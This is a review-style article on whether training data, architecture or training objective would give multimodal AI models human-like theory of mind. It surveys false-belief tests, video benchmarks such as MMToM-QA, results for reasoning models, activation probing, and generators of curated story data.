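# Training data, architecture or objective: what would give multimodal models human-like theory of mind?

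## Theory of mind, how it is tested, and how multimodal models are trained

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term when they asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have this ability (Leslie, 1994). The word "theory" fits because people cannot observe another mind directly and have to infer mental states from what others do and say.

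Researchers now ask the same question about language models, including multimodal models, which also take images, video or sound as input. Multimodal models often do worse than people on tests of theory of mind, and researchers disagree about how to fix this. Some would change the training data, some the architecture (how the network is put together), and some the objective (the score that training adjusts the model to improve).

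### The Sally-Anne test and orders of belief

The classic test uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. Most children pass from about the age of four, while younger ones tend to choose the box, where the marble really is. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, took the method from an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner and used it to compare autistic children with two control groups. They found that 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children.

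The test depends on Sally having a false belief, one that does not match the world. If she had stayed and watched, a child could answer correctly just by naming the marble's location, and the experimenter would not learn whether the child had considered Sally's mind. Leslie (2000) points out that the prediction also depends on Sally wanting the marble, since otherwise she would not look for it.

Sally's belief is first-order, Anne's belief about Sally's belief is second-order, and higher orders nest in the same way. In the original scene, a second-order question ("Where does Anne think Sally will look?") has the same answer as the first-order one, because Anne knows that Sally was away. Experimenters therefore add a secret observer. In the story used in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, a modelling study of children's mistakes, a boy passing the window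 sees a girl move some chocolate without her noticing him. In the equivalent version of the Sally and Anne scene, Sally looks back through the keyhole without Anne's knowledge.

| Question | Order | Sally is away | Sally watches through the keyhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | none (a fact) | box | box |
| Where will Sally look? | first | basket | box |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | second | basket | basket |

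In the keyhole version, a child who wrongly answers "box" to the last question may have considered only Sally's own belief, or no one's belief at all. Likewise, a model's wrong answer alone seldom shows which step went wrong.

### A multimodal test item

A language model can take the Sally-Anne test as a written story, but the story states who left, who moved what, and in which order, so the model doesn't have to work this out itself. In *Through the Theory of Mind's Eye*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that reasoning about mental states over time calls for video. They also pointed to a known weakness of text-only models. Given a story about a chocolate box secretly filled with marbles, a model correctly predicts that the person who receives it will expect chocolates, but it makes the same prediction when the box is transparent and the person could see the marbles.

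*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first question-answering test of theory of mind to combine video and text. It has 600 questions about 134 videos, made in a household simulator, of a person looking for everyday objects. Each question comes with a video clip, a written description of the rooms and the person's actions, and two possible answers, one clearly more likely than the other.

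In one item, a woman called Emily walks from the bathroom to the kitchen, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads for another. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. According to the text, there is a wine glass on a kitchen table and a cupcake in the microwave, but there are no cupcakes in the cabinets. The video shows Emily passing the wine glass without picking it up, so the right answer is the cupcake.

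To reach that answer by reasoning, a solver first has to see the scene, including the glass and Emily's path past it. It also has to track what Emily herself has seen, which differs from what the video and text reveal. She has seen the glass but not the inside of the microwave. The solver then has to infer what she wants from what she does. If she wanted a wine glass, she would have picked up the one in front of her, whereas searching closed containers makes sense if she wants something she has not yet found. Finally, the solver has to match this conclusion to one of the options.

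Half of the questions are about what a person believes, assuming that the person has a particular goal. For example, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that contains a bag of chips, a remote control and a bottle of wine. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one inside? She most likely does, although there isn't one. This is a false belief, as in the Sally-Anne test, but here nobody has moved anything and the only evidence for the belief is her action.

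People answered 93% of the questions in *MMToM-QA* correctly when they had both video and text, 82.5% with the text alone and 68.9% with the video alone. Guessing would give 50%. Both inputs evidently help, the text more than the video. *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a later test with several interacting people, argued that the video and text in *MMToM-QA* each cover all aspects of the scene, which makes it hard to tell what a solver could get from only one of them. When characters in *MuMA-ToM* interact without talking, part of the event appears in the text and the rest in the video.

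Newer tests also cover more than beliefs about objects. *CoMMET* (2026) builds on story booklets from developmental psychology and tests seven kinds of mental state, as well as moral reasoning. In one story, a boy called Leo wants a red race car but changes his mind when he sees a blue robot. His mother still thinks he wants the car. A series of questions follows, including why she thinks so.

### How a multimodal model is built

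Most multimodal models combine a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. ZAYA1-VL-8B, a small model from the company Zyphra, follows this pattern with some refinements (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026, *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*). The vision encoder, a network that developers usually reuse from earlier training on images, divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each patch. The connector, a much smaller network, merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one list and converts it into the format that the language model uses for tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The language model then processes the picture as a series of tokens alongside those of the question.

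The language model learns by next-token prediction. Let *v* stand for the vision tokens, *x* for the question and *y*₀, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of the correct answer. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability

P(*y*₀, …, *y*ₙ | *v*, *x*) = P(*y*₀ | *v*, *x*) × P(*y*₁ | *v*, *x*, *y*₀) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *v*, *x*, *y*₀, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

The model assigns a probability to each token of the answer, given the picture, the question and the answer so far, and training raises the product of these probabilities. The score includes only text tokens, so the model uses vision tokens as input but is not trained to predict the next frame of a video.

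Some recent models are built differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents a family of models with ready-made vision encoders, along with one 12-billion-parameter version that has no encoder and feeds image patches into the language model through a single simple projection. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes "native" pre-training, in which one network learns from mixed images and text from the start. Even there, the training score covers only text tokens, so the training signal stays much the same despite the change in architecture.

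### What the training stages contain

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives an unusually full account of the training data. In pre-training, the developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of image captions, visual knowledge and text found in images. They then trained the whole model on a little over two trillion more. The data included captions, web pages and books with pictures, entries on animals, landmarks and products, scanned documents, exercises in locating and counting objects, spatial puzzles, computer code, video, and more than 60 million school and university exercises, but the report lists no category for mental states.

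The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Qwen3-VL's developers used about 1.2 million examples, two thirds of them with images or video. They chose these examples to cover practical uses such as reading long technical documents and tracking objects through a video.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, much of which is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, and a simple rule rewards the attempts whose final answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under this name, gives a fixed positive reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes a version for images in which the rule compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, so the reasoning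 before it is not rewarded by itself. Qwen Team applied such rewards to about 30,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects. In a further round, it rewarded the model for following instructions and matching human preferences, using other models to judge the open-ended cases.

An experiment outside theory of mind shows that the same reward can build different skills depending on the training inputs. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness and format. Its accuracy at finding a target in scenes more crowded than any in training rose from 0.425 to 0.875. Training on blank grey images produced almost none of this gain. With real images, adding a caption that already answered the training question cut the gain by nearly two thirds. The reward strengthens whatever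 method leads to the right answer, so visual skill develops less when the model can get the answer from text. If this also holds for social questions, rewarding correct answers would build reasoning about minds only where no easier method works.

None of these stages, then, trains directly on mental states, though the data contain them. Novels, films and conversations are full of people who want things and are mistaken about things, and some representation of what a character expected may well help a model predict the next word after "She opened the drawer, but the keys". But mental states affect training only where the text happens to depend on them, and the model is not scored on whether it has tracked them correctly. Much of the dispute is about whether this incidental exposure is enough.

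### Where the dispute began

The dispute developed around text-only models. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave two written tests to GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. Their results are now dated, but their diagnosis still frames the discussion.

SocialIQA has 1,954 three-option questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. GPT-3 answered 55% correctly at best, more than 30 points below people. It did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main character of a situation than on questions about anyone else. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which would suit Aubrey, instead of the correct answer, that Tracy will want to let Aubrey know she is appreciated.

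The other test, ToMi, uses short, program-generated Sally-Anne stories with two possible locations as answers. GPT-3 scored at most 60% on questions about what characters believe, where guessing gives 50%, but 90–100% on factual questions about where the object was or is. This gap is the more informative of the two results because it rules out the explanation that the model could not follow the stories.

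Sap and colleagues traced the weakness to data, architecture and training method, drawing on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Such models learn mostly from what they called static text, such as news, books and encyclopaedia articles for a general audience. Writers leave out what their readers already know, so much ordinary social knowledge is never written down. Static text also contains the words someone chose, but not why they chose them or which words they avoided. If someone asks where Taylor lives and is told "somewhere in the U.S.", they gather that the speaker does not know or does not want to say, but a model has only the sentence. Static text also does not show whether a listener understood the words or how they reacted. And since most texts follow one protagonist, they describe the minds of secondary characters less, which would fit GPT-3's pattern on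 SocialIQA.

They therefore suggested several possible remedies: training on dialogues or on texts that spell out intentions and mental states, architectures and training objectives with a built-in bias towards representing people (perhaps acquired without supervision), and learning through interaction. They doubted that larger models alone would be enough.

Sap and colleagues argued for this diagnosis but did not test it by varying the data, the architecture or the objective, and they called part of it speculation. Their evidence on scale was mixed. Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better, but Sap and colleagues also cited a score of 73% on SocialIQA for PaLM, a bigger model from Google, which fits poorly with the claim that size helps little. Later models did much better on written tests. GPT-4 solved three quarters of the false-belief tasks that the psychologist Michal Kosinski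 had written for language models, and the strongest models now routinely pass the classic stories. Researchers still dispute how much of this success comes from shortcuts, which are surface rules that give the right answers without any reasoning about minds.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, but it still answered fewer than half of a set of four-option social questions correctly. They called for richer curated datasets and alternative architectures, as earlier researchers had.

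### Five answers and a question in two parts

There are five proposed answers. The first is that theory of mind will come from general training, along with other abilities, as models grow and reason better. The second is that models need curated data, meaning examples made or selected to teach theory of mind, usually with mental-state labels (annotations of what a character believes, wants or feels). The third, held by Jin and colleagues, is that a system should represent beliefs and goals explicitly and infer which of them would make the observed actions sensible. The fourth is that models will learn patterns in how minds work from large amounts of observed behaviour, without labels. The fifth is that a model must interact with others and learn from how they respond.

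In choosing among training data, architecture and objective, an approach that could work without purpose-made data has a practical advantage. Sap and colleagues noted that socially rich texts are hard to find and costly to produce. Some approaches avoid purpose-made data only in part. Jin and colleagues trained their system on no example questions, but they used simulated households in which every character's goals and beliefs were recorded.

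The answer also depends on what "human-like" means. The simplest standard is matching people's accuracy. But people's scores on the household test dropped 24 points when they had only the video. A model that scored 93% with or without the text would be more accurate than people and, in that respect, less like them. Stricter standards would require a model to make the mistakes people make, to have difficulty with what children learn late, or to act well on its inferences about others as well as state them correctly.

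## The view that general training is enough

On this view, a model acquires theory of mind through general training, with no special data, architecture or objective. It learns to predict what people say and do, which is hard to do without some grasp of what they believe and want.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) presents the best-known version of the argument. Kosinski pointed out that language is full of sentences like "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy". To continue such a text well, a model has to distinguish Akasha's mood, Floriane's belief about it and Virginie's belief about Floriane's belief. Next-token prediction therefore favours internal mechanisms that make these distinctions, even though no developer designed them. Kosinski also drew a parallel with children, whose theory of mind develops late if they have little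 exposure to language. If he is right, written text holds enough social knowledge despite the gaps that Sap and colleagues found.

### Human-level scores on written tests

Kosinski's test had 40 false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model has to complete two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend she has found. A model could get the second one right by always answering as if characters were mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three versions in which Sam is not mistaken, because she looks inside first, because the label is correct, or because a cousin tells her about the popcorn and she believes him. He then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories. A model solved the task only if it got all 16 completions right. Picking between the two snacks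 at random would achieve this once in 65,536 attempts on average.

GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75% of the tasks, about the average for six-year-olds across 178 earlier studies, most of which used more lenient scoring. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) solved 20%, and small models solved none.

The added controls sharply lowered the older models' scores. In the first version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) reported that GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) solved 70% of the tasks. With revised stories and the controls, the same model solved 5%, while GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. Much of the early success therefore appears to come from a shortcut, but most of GPT-4's does not, or at least not from such a simple one.

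Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the opening sentence, which says only that the bag is full of popcorn, the model predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. This prediction shifted towards chocolate when the story mentioned the label, and settled on chocolate once the story said that Sam did not look inside. Throughout the story, the model predicted that the bag actually contained popcorn.

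*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people on a wider set of abilities. In 2023 the researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B tests of false belief, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories" that involve things like lies and misunderstandings. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. The researchers also wrote new items for the published tests, in case the models had memorised the old ones. On false belief, people and all three models were close to perfect. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but worse on faux pas.

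In one faux pas story, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story did not make this clear. To test whether GPT-4 had failed to infer the speaker's ignorance in such stories, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. They then wrote stories in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, and GPT-4's answers shifted accordingly. LLaMA2-70B had scored higher than people on the original faux pas test, but it gave similar answers to these new stories and to neutral ones, so its high score probably came from a bias toward answering that people don't know.

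Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution came from training meant to stop it from asserting things without enough evidence. If so, a model can score low on a test of an ability that general training has already given it, because a later stage of general training keeps it from showing that ability.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, studied more deeply nested mental states. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. They collected 29,259 responses from UK adults, who each judged only one statement and so could not improve with practice. They count the reader's own thought as the first order, which the usual count for Sally-Anne stories leaves out, so their third to sixth orders appear below as second to fifth.

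| Order | GPT-4 (January 2024) | Flan-PaLM (February 2023) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 94.6% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Third | 73.2% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Fourth | 82.1% | 76.8% | 98.2% |
| Fifth | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |

Overall, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from adults. The only order at which they differed significantly was the fourth, where adults did better. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 exceeded adults at the deepest level, but that difference was not significant. Adults were also scored as a group, with a statement counted as correct if most people judged it correctly. Each percentage is based on only 14 statements, presented under four conditions, and the scores go up and down instead of falling steadily with depth, so the wording of particular statements may matter as much as the nesting.

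Comparing Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM gives more evidence about training. Both have 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only Flan-PaLM was further trained to follow instructions, and it did significantly better. GPT-3.5 was also trained to follow instructions, but with 175 billion parameters it did no better than chance. In these results, neither size nor general fine-tuning was enough alone, but a large model with general fine-tuning reached near-adult scores.

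### Trivial alterations

Soon after Kosinski's first version appeared, the psychologist Tomer Ullman published *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which took some of Kosinski's examples and changed details that should have changed the answers. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still discusses the best-known change, the transparent container that Chen and colleagues also pointed to. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original popcorn story, answered the transparent version as if the label still misled Sam. In Ullman's view, a model that understood why the label misleads Sam in the original would also have understood why it doesn't when the container is transparent.

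Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures do not show how often a model fails. He added that the model might not understand transparency, much as a child may fail an intelligence test item because the child does not know what a regatta is.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested explanations of this kind by changing the transparent-container story in small steps. They found that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This partly supports Kosinski, since the model may have had trouble with the container rather than with belief in general. But knowing that people learn things by seeing them is a basic part of theory of mind, so it would be strange for a model to lack this knowledge and have the rest.

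The alterations are also harder for people than the word "trivial" suggests. When Strachan and colleagues tested similar ones in late 2023, the GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations. A fair test of a model's robustness needs a human score on the same altered stories.

Passing controls does not rule out every alternative explanation. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), replying to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, asked for tests that rule out associative learning, as researchers on animal minds try to do. A model may have learned to link the words directly from stories in which people who look inside a bag turn out to be right and people who don't turn out to be wrong. Kosinski would answer that he expects theory of mind to emerge from exposure to such stories, in models as in children. The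 two sides then disagree about how widely the learned pattern must generalize before it counts as theory of mind.

### Do reasoning models hold up better?

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. If theory of mind benefits from general reasoning, these models should do better on theory-of-mind tests, especially those that use altered stories.

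de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude that can answer with or without reasoning first. They scored both the answer and the explanation. On first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories, all the models were perfect except Grok-3-mini, which scored 0.67 at second order. Strange stories were almost as easy for them.

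To test robustness, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since newer models might have seen the originals in training. In one, Jake himself puts toys into a shoe box, closes it and labels it, then reads "nike shoes" on the label. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. Across the ten questions that at least one model could fully answer, Claude scored 10 points with reasoning and 7 without. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but adds no new form of theory of mind. That would fit the general-training view, because ordinary pre-training would supply the ability and reasoning training would make it reliable. However, ten questions are very few, and Claude has had reasoning training even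 when its reasoning is switched off.

Almost every model failed two of the new stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, not knowing what has happened, and the question is where he will look for the flower. The expected answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. All the models answered the chest, and Claude classified the story as a classic false-belief task in its reasoning summary. The other story is similar, but uses a transparent bag and an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got at least half marks.

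De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require picturing the scene. If so, giving a multimodal model a picture might help, but they tested only text. The models may also have recognised a familiar plot and given its usual ending. No people took this version of the test, so many of them might also have said "the chest", at least on a quick reading.

De Haan and colleagues cite scores from another group's work that make the familiar-plot explanation more plausible. On a reworded version of ToMi, OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) answered all the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o (2024), which had no reasoning training, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. The reasoning model had the higher average, but it seems to have answered as if characters were usually wrong, which is the shortcut that Kosinski's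 controls were meant to catch. Results were more favourable on FANToM, which uses conversations that some characters partly miss. A model gets credit there only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly, and o1-preview did so 44.4% of the time, against 11.1% for GPT-4o.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about reasoning models in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. They compared related models on three written benchmarks. HiToM has Sally-Anne-like stories with some deceptive characters, and asks up to fourth-order questions with as many as 15 answer options. ToMATO asks about the mental states of people in conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. Each cell below gives the score without reasoning first.

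| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, two modes | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, two modes | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

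Reasoning helped in every pair on ToMBench, hurt in every pair on ToMATO and gave mixed results on HiToM. The Qwen3 rows are the cleanest comparison, since the same network runs in both modes. On HiToM's fourth-order questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8%, while its reasoning counterpart R1 scored 19.6%. OpenAI's o3 also did worse with more reasoning, scoring 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest.

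Gong and colleagues concluded that skill in mathematics and code does not fully transfer to social questions. A model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics, but it can check little when guessing what someone thinks, so long reasoning may lead it to abandon a correct first answer. They also found that reasoning models often worked backwards from the answer options. When they removed the options from HiToM, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while that of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell by about five points.

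Some of these failures may have a simpler explanation, which is that the answers were cut off before the model reached a conclusion. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever they could set a limit. That is about 8,000 characters, at roughly four characters per token, and R1's errors on HiToM cluster in answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Cut-off answers would also help explain why Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 70.6% on HiToM when the researchers stopped its reasoning early and made it answer. Gong and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and it fits the small losses on ToMATO less well, because answer length and errors were less closely linked there.

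The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. De Haan and colleagues mostly used short stories and tested whether models cope with unexpected changes. Gong and colleagues measured accuracy on large benchmarks, including stories with many moves and much deeper nesting, but did not test Ullman-style alterations. Both studies tested R1, which did well in one and badly in the other, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the different results. The results suggest that reasoning training helps models read an altered story carefully, but does not help on every kind of social question and can lead models to see false beliefs where there are none. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the low scores do not establish limits on current models.

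### Progress on questions about images

Most of this evidence comes from text. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) introduces an image benchmark, CulturalToM-VQA, on which several generations of models can be compared. It has 5,095 four-option questions about 394 pictures of social scenes and rituals from many cultures. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and human annotators checked them. The questions cover emotions, false beliefs, irony and hints, breaches of social norms, and what several people in a scene know or see. On a sample of 481 questions, the majority answer of three people was right 98.3% of the time.

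The researchers tested ten openly available models released between May 2023 and August 2025. They used three kinds of prompt, asking the model to answer directly, to think step by step, or to list the objects in the picture and how they relate before answering.

| Model | Released | Direct answer | Step by step | Scene listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | May 2023 | 25.7% | 64.8% | 47.3% |
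| Qwen-VL-Chat | August 2023 | 57.5% | 42.1% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | January 2024 | 71.3% | 60.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 93.9% | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | March 2025 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | August 2025 | 88.2% | 92.0% | 91.6% |

The step-by-step scores for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 come from a rerun with a limit of 1,024 tokens. With the original limit of 256, the models scored 39.2% and 31.9% because many answers were cut off. Setting the token limit too low can evidently make the results of a reasoning study badly wrong.

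Two trends in the table favour general training. Models improved greatly within about a year without getting much bigger, so the gains must have come from better data, training or design. Special prompts also came to matter less. Prompting models to think step by step added 39 points for InstructBLIP but less than one for Phi-4, perhaps because newer models already did unprompted what older ones needed a prompt to do. The one clear exception was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (September 2024), which scored 15.8% when asked directly, worse than guessing, and 64.3% when it listed the scene first.

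But the newer models did almost as well without the pictures. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 95.7% with the image and 94.6% without it, while the older Qwen-VL-Chat scored 60.9% and 39.8%. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute this to how they made the test. Their annotators had removed undignified portrayals of people, so the right answers tended to describe harmonious or competent behaviour. Models trained to be helpful and harmless could therefore do well by choosing the most positive option. Part of the improvement between generations may come from better guessing from text. False belief remained the hardest category, with scores from 19% to 83%, and on tests that use video, models still often score lower than people.

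### Looking inside the model

A model can answer correctly without tracking a character's belief, so some researchers look for a representation of that belief inside the network. As a model processes a story, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers train a small, separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the character's belief from these activations.

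Take a large set of Sally-Anne stories in which Sally sometimes sees the marble move and sometimes doesn't. Let *h* be the activations at the last word of a story. Researchers fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

is close to 1 when Sally believes the marble is in the basket and close to 0 when she believes it is in the box. They then try the probe on stories they did not use for fitting. The marble's real location has to vary independently of Sally's belief, since otherwise the probe might only be reading where the marble is.

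If the probe works, the activations contain information about Sally's belief, but the model may not be using it. To find out, researchers replace *h* with *h* + α*w*, where α sets the size of the change, while the model is processing a story. If the answer to "Where will Sally look?" changes from "box" to "basket" while the answer to "Where is the marble?" stays the same, then this direction in the activations helps to produce the model's answers about belief. Changes of the same size in random directions should not have the same effect.

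Kosinski cites work in which researchers accurately decoded other people's beliefs from the activations of language models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, a 2025 review, mentions a search for information about true and false beliefs that used materials first written for single-neuron recordings in people. Al Nazi and colleagues describe a 2025 study of models that also take images, in which Li and colleagues identified attention heads that help to keep different perspectives apart. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Intervening on these heads improved the models' answers without further training.

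That last result is good evidence for the general-training view. If adjusting a few activations is enough to improve the answers, the model must already have had some of the information it needed but wasn't using it. It would then make sense to look for better ways to use what the model learned from general training before collecting new data.

Still, a probe's results depend on the stories and labels used to fit it. In most Sally-Anne stories, a character who leaves the room ends up with a false belief, so a probe could succeed by detecting that Sally left. An intervention along the same direction might then change the answer by making the model treat her as absent. Beliefs about objects' locations are also only a small part of theory of mind, and a model with a direction for them need not have one for wishes, emotions or hints. The evidence would be far more convincing if a probe fitted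 to Sally-Anne stories could also identify, without refitting, what Sam believes about a transparent bag of popcorn.

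## The view that models need curated theory-of-mind data

On this view, general training teaches a model a lot about people but gives it little practice in tracking who believes what. In most text and video, everyone involved knows the same facts, so a model can predict what comes next without distinguishing one person's beliefs from another's, or from the truth. To learn to make these distinctions, it needs examples in which the right answer depends on them.

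In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how seldom stories that test theory of mind arise by chance. They used a program to generate 1,000 random stories in which two to four people enter and leave rooms and move objects. They called a question about a character's belief "interesting" if the answer would change with the character it asks about. However many people and moves the stories had, at least 78% of them produced no interesting question, either first-order or second-order. This figure does not tell us how rare such examples are in real training data, which includes novels and films whose writers create misunderstandings on purpose. But the random stories had the same elements as the Sally-Anne test and still seldom produced a false belief.

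In a second experiment, which tests the effect of training more directly, Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 85,000 examples each and varied the share of stories that required theory of mind from none to all. The models needed a high share to do well on ToMi, the benchmark of short Sally-Anne stories. All five models had the same amount of training data, so the difference came from the kind of stories in it.

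### A program that searches for hard stories

ExploreToM, a generator built by Sclar and colleagues, first prompts a language model for a setting, with characters and their roles, a place, objects, containers and topics of conversation. A program then assembles a plot from a fixed list of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move or alter an object, and talk in private or to everyone present. The researchers coded by hand when each action is possible and how it changes the world and each character's beliefs.

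Suppose Anne leaves the kitchen, and Beth then salts an apple while Diane secretly watches. The program records that the apple is salted, that Beth and Diane know this, that Anne does not, and that Beth is unaware that Diane knows. It can then generate the question "Does Beth think that Diane knows the apple is salted?" and its answer. This step doesn't use a language model, so the answers are very reliable.

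To find plots that a particular model gets wrong, the program uses A* search, a standard method that explores a branching set of options by extending the most promising one first. It gives each partial story *s* a score

f(*s*) = g(*s*) + h(*s*)

and extends the stories with low scores. Here g(*s*) is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far. The second term, h(*s*), is 0.1 times the share of 50 random continuations that fail to meet the researchers' requirements, such as the number of characters. If the model answers 40% of the questions correctly and half of the continuations fail, the score is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. The program would extend this story before one with an accuracy of 70%.

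GPT-4o (as of December 2024) answered only 9% of first-order questions correctly on the hardest set of stories that the search found for it. The search contributed less to this difficulty than the score suggests. When the researchers instead generated many stories with the same budget and kept the hardest, the model they tested scored only two points higher, although those stories were longer.

Finally, a language model turns the bare plot into natural prose, one action at a time, and another check discards versions that no longer fit the recorded beliefs. The answers are somewhat less reliable after this step. A human reader agreed with 99 of 100 answers for the bare plots, but 89 of 100 for the finished stories.

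### Households, film clips and written reasoning

For video, household simulators like the one behind *MMToM-QA* can supply each character's true goals and beliefs, because the designers set the goals and control what the character sees. The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes one such collection with 1,011 training tasks, including setting a table and washing dishes.

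Richer labels still take human work. In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made 590 simulated scenes to teach a robot to help people. In one, Alice returns to a room and walks around looking for something that is no longer where she left it. The robot should notice her mistake and correct it. GPT-4o drafted the scripts, and five annotators removed the implausible ones. The researchers acted out each script in a simulator, which took 25 to 70 minutes per scene. For every scene, the annotators wrote down what was happening, what the person and the robot each believed, what the robot wanted and intended, and what it should decide and do.

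Films and everyday recordings show real expressions and conversation, which simulators reproduce poorly, but they don't come with labels for mental states, so people have to add them. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes Social-IQ as a set of about 1,250 YouTube clips, each some 20 seconds long, with about 7,500 multiple-choice questions on people's intentions, motives and reactions. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) discusses MovieGraphs, which represents each film clip as a network of characters, relationships, interactions and motivations.

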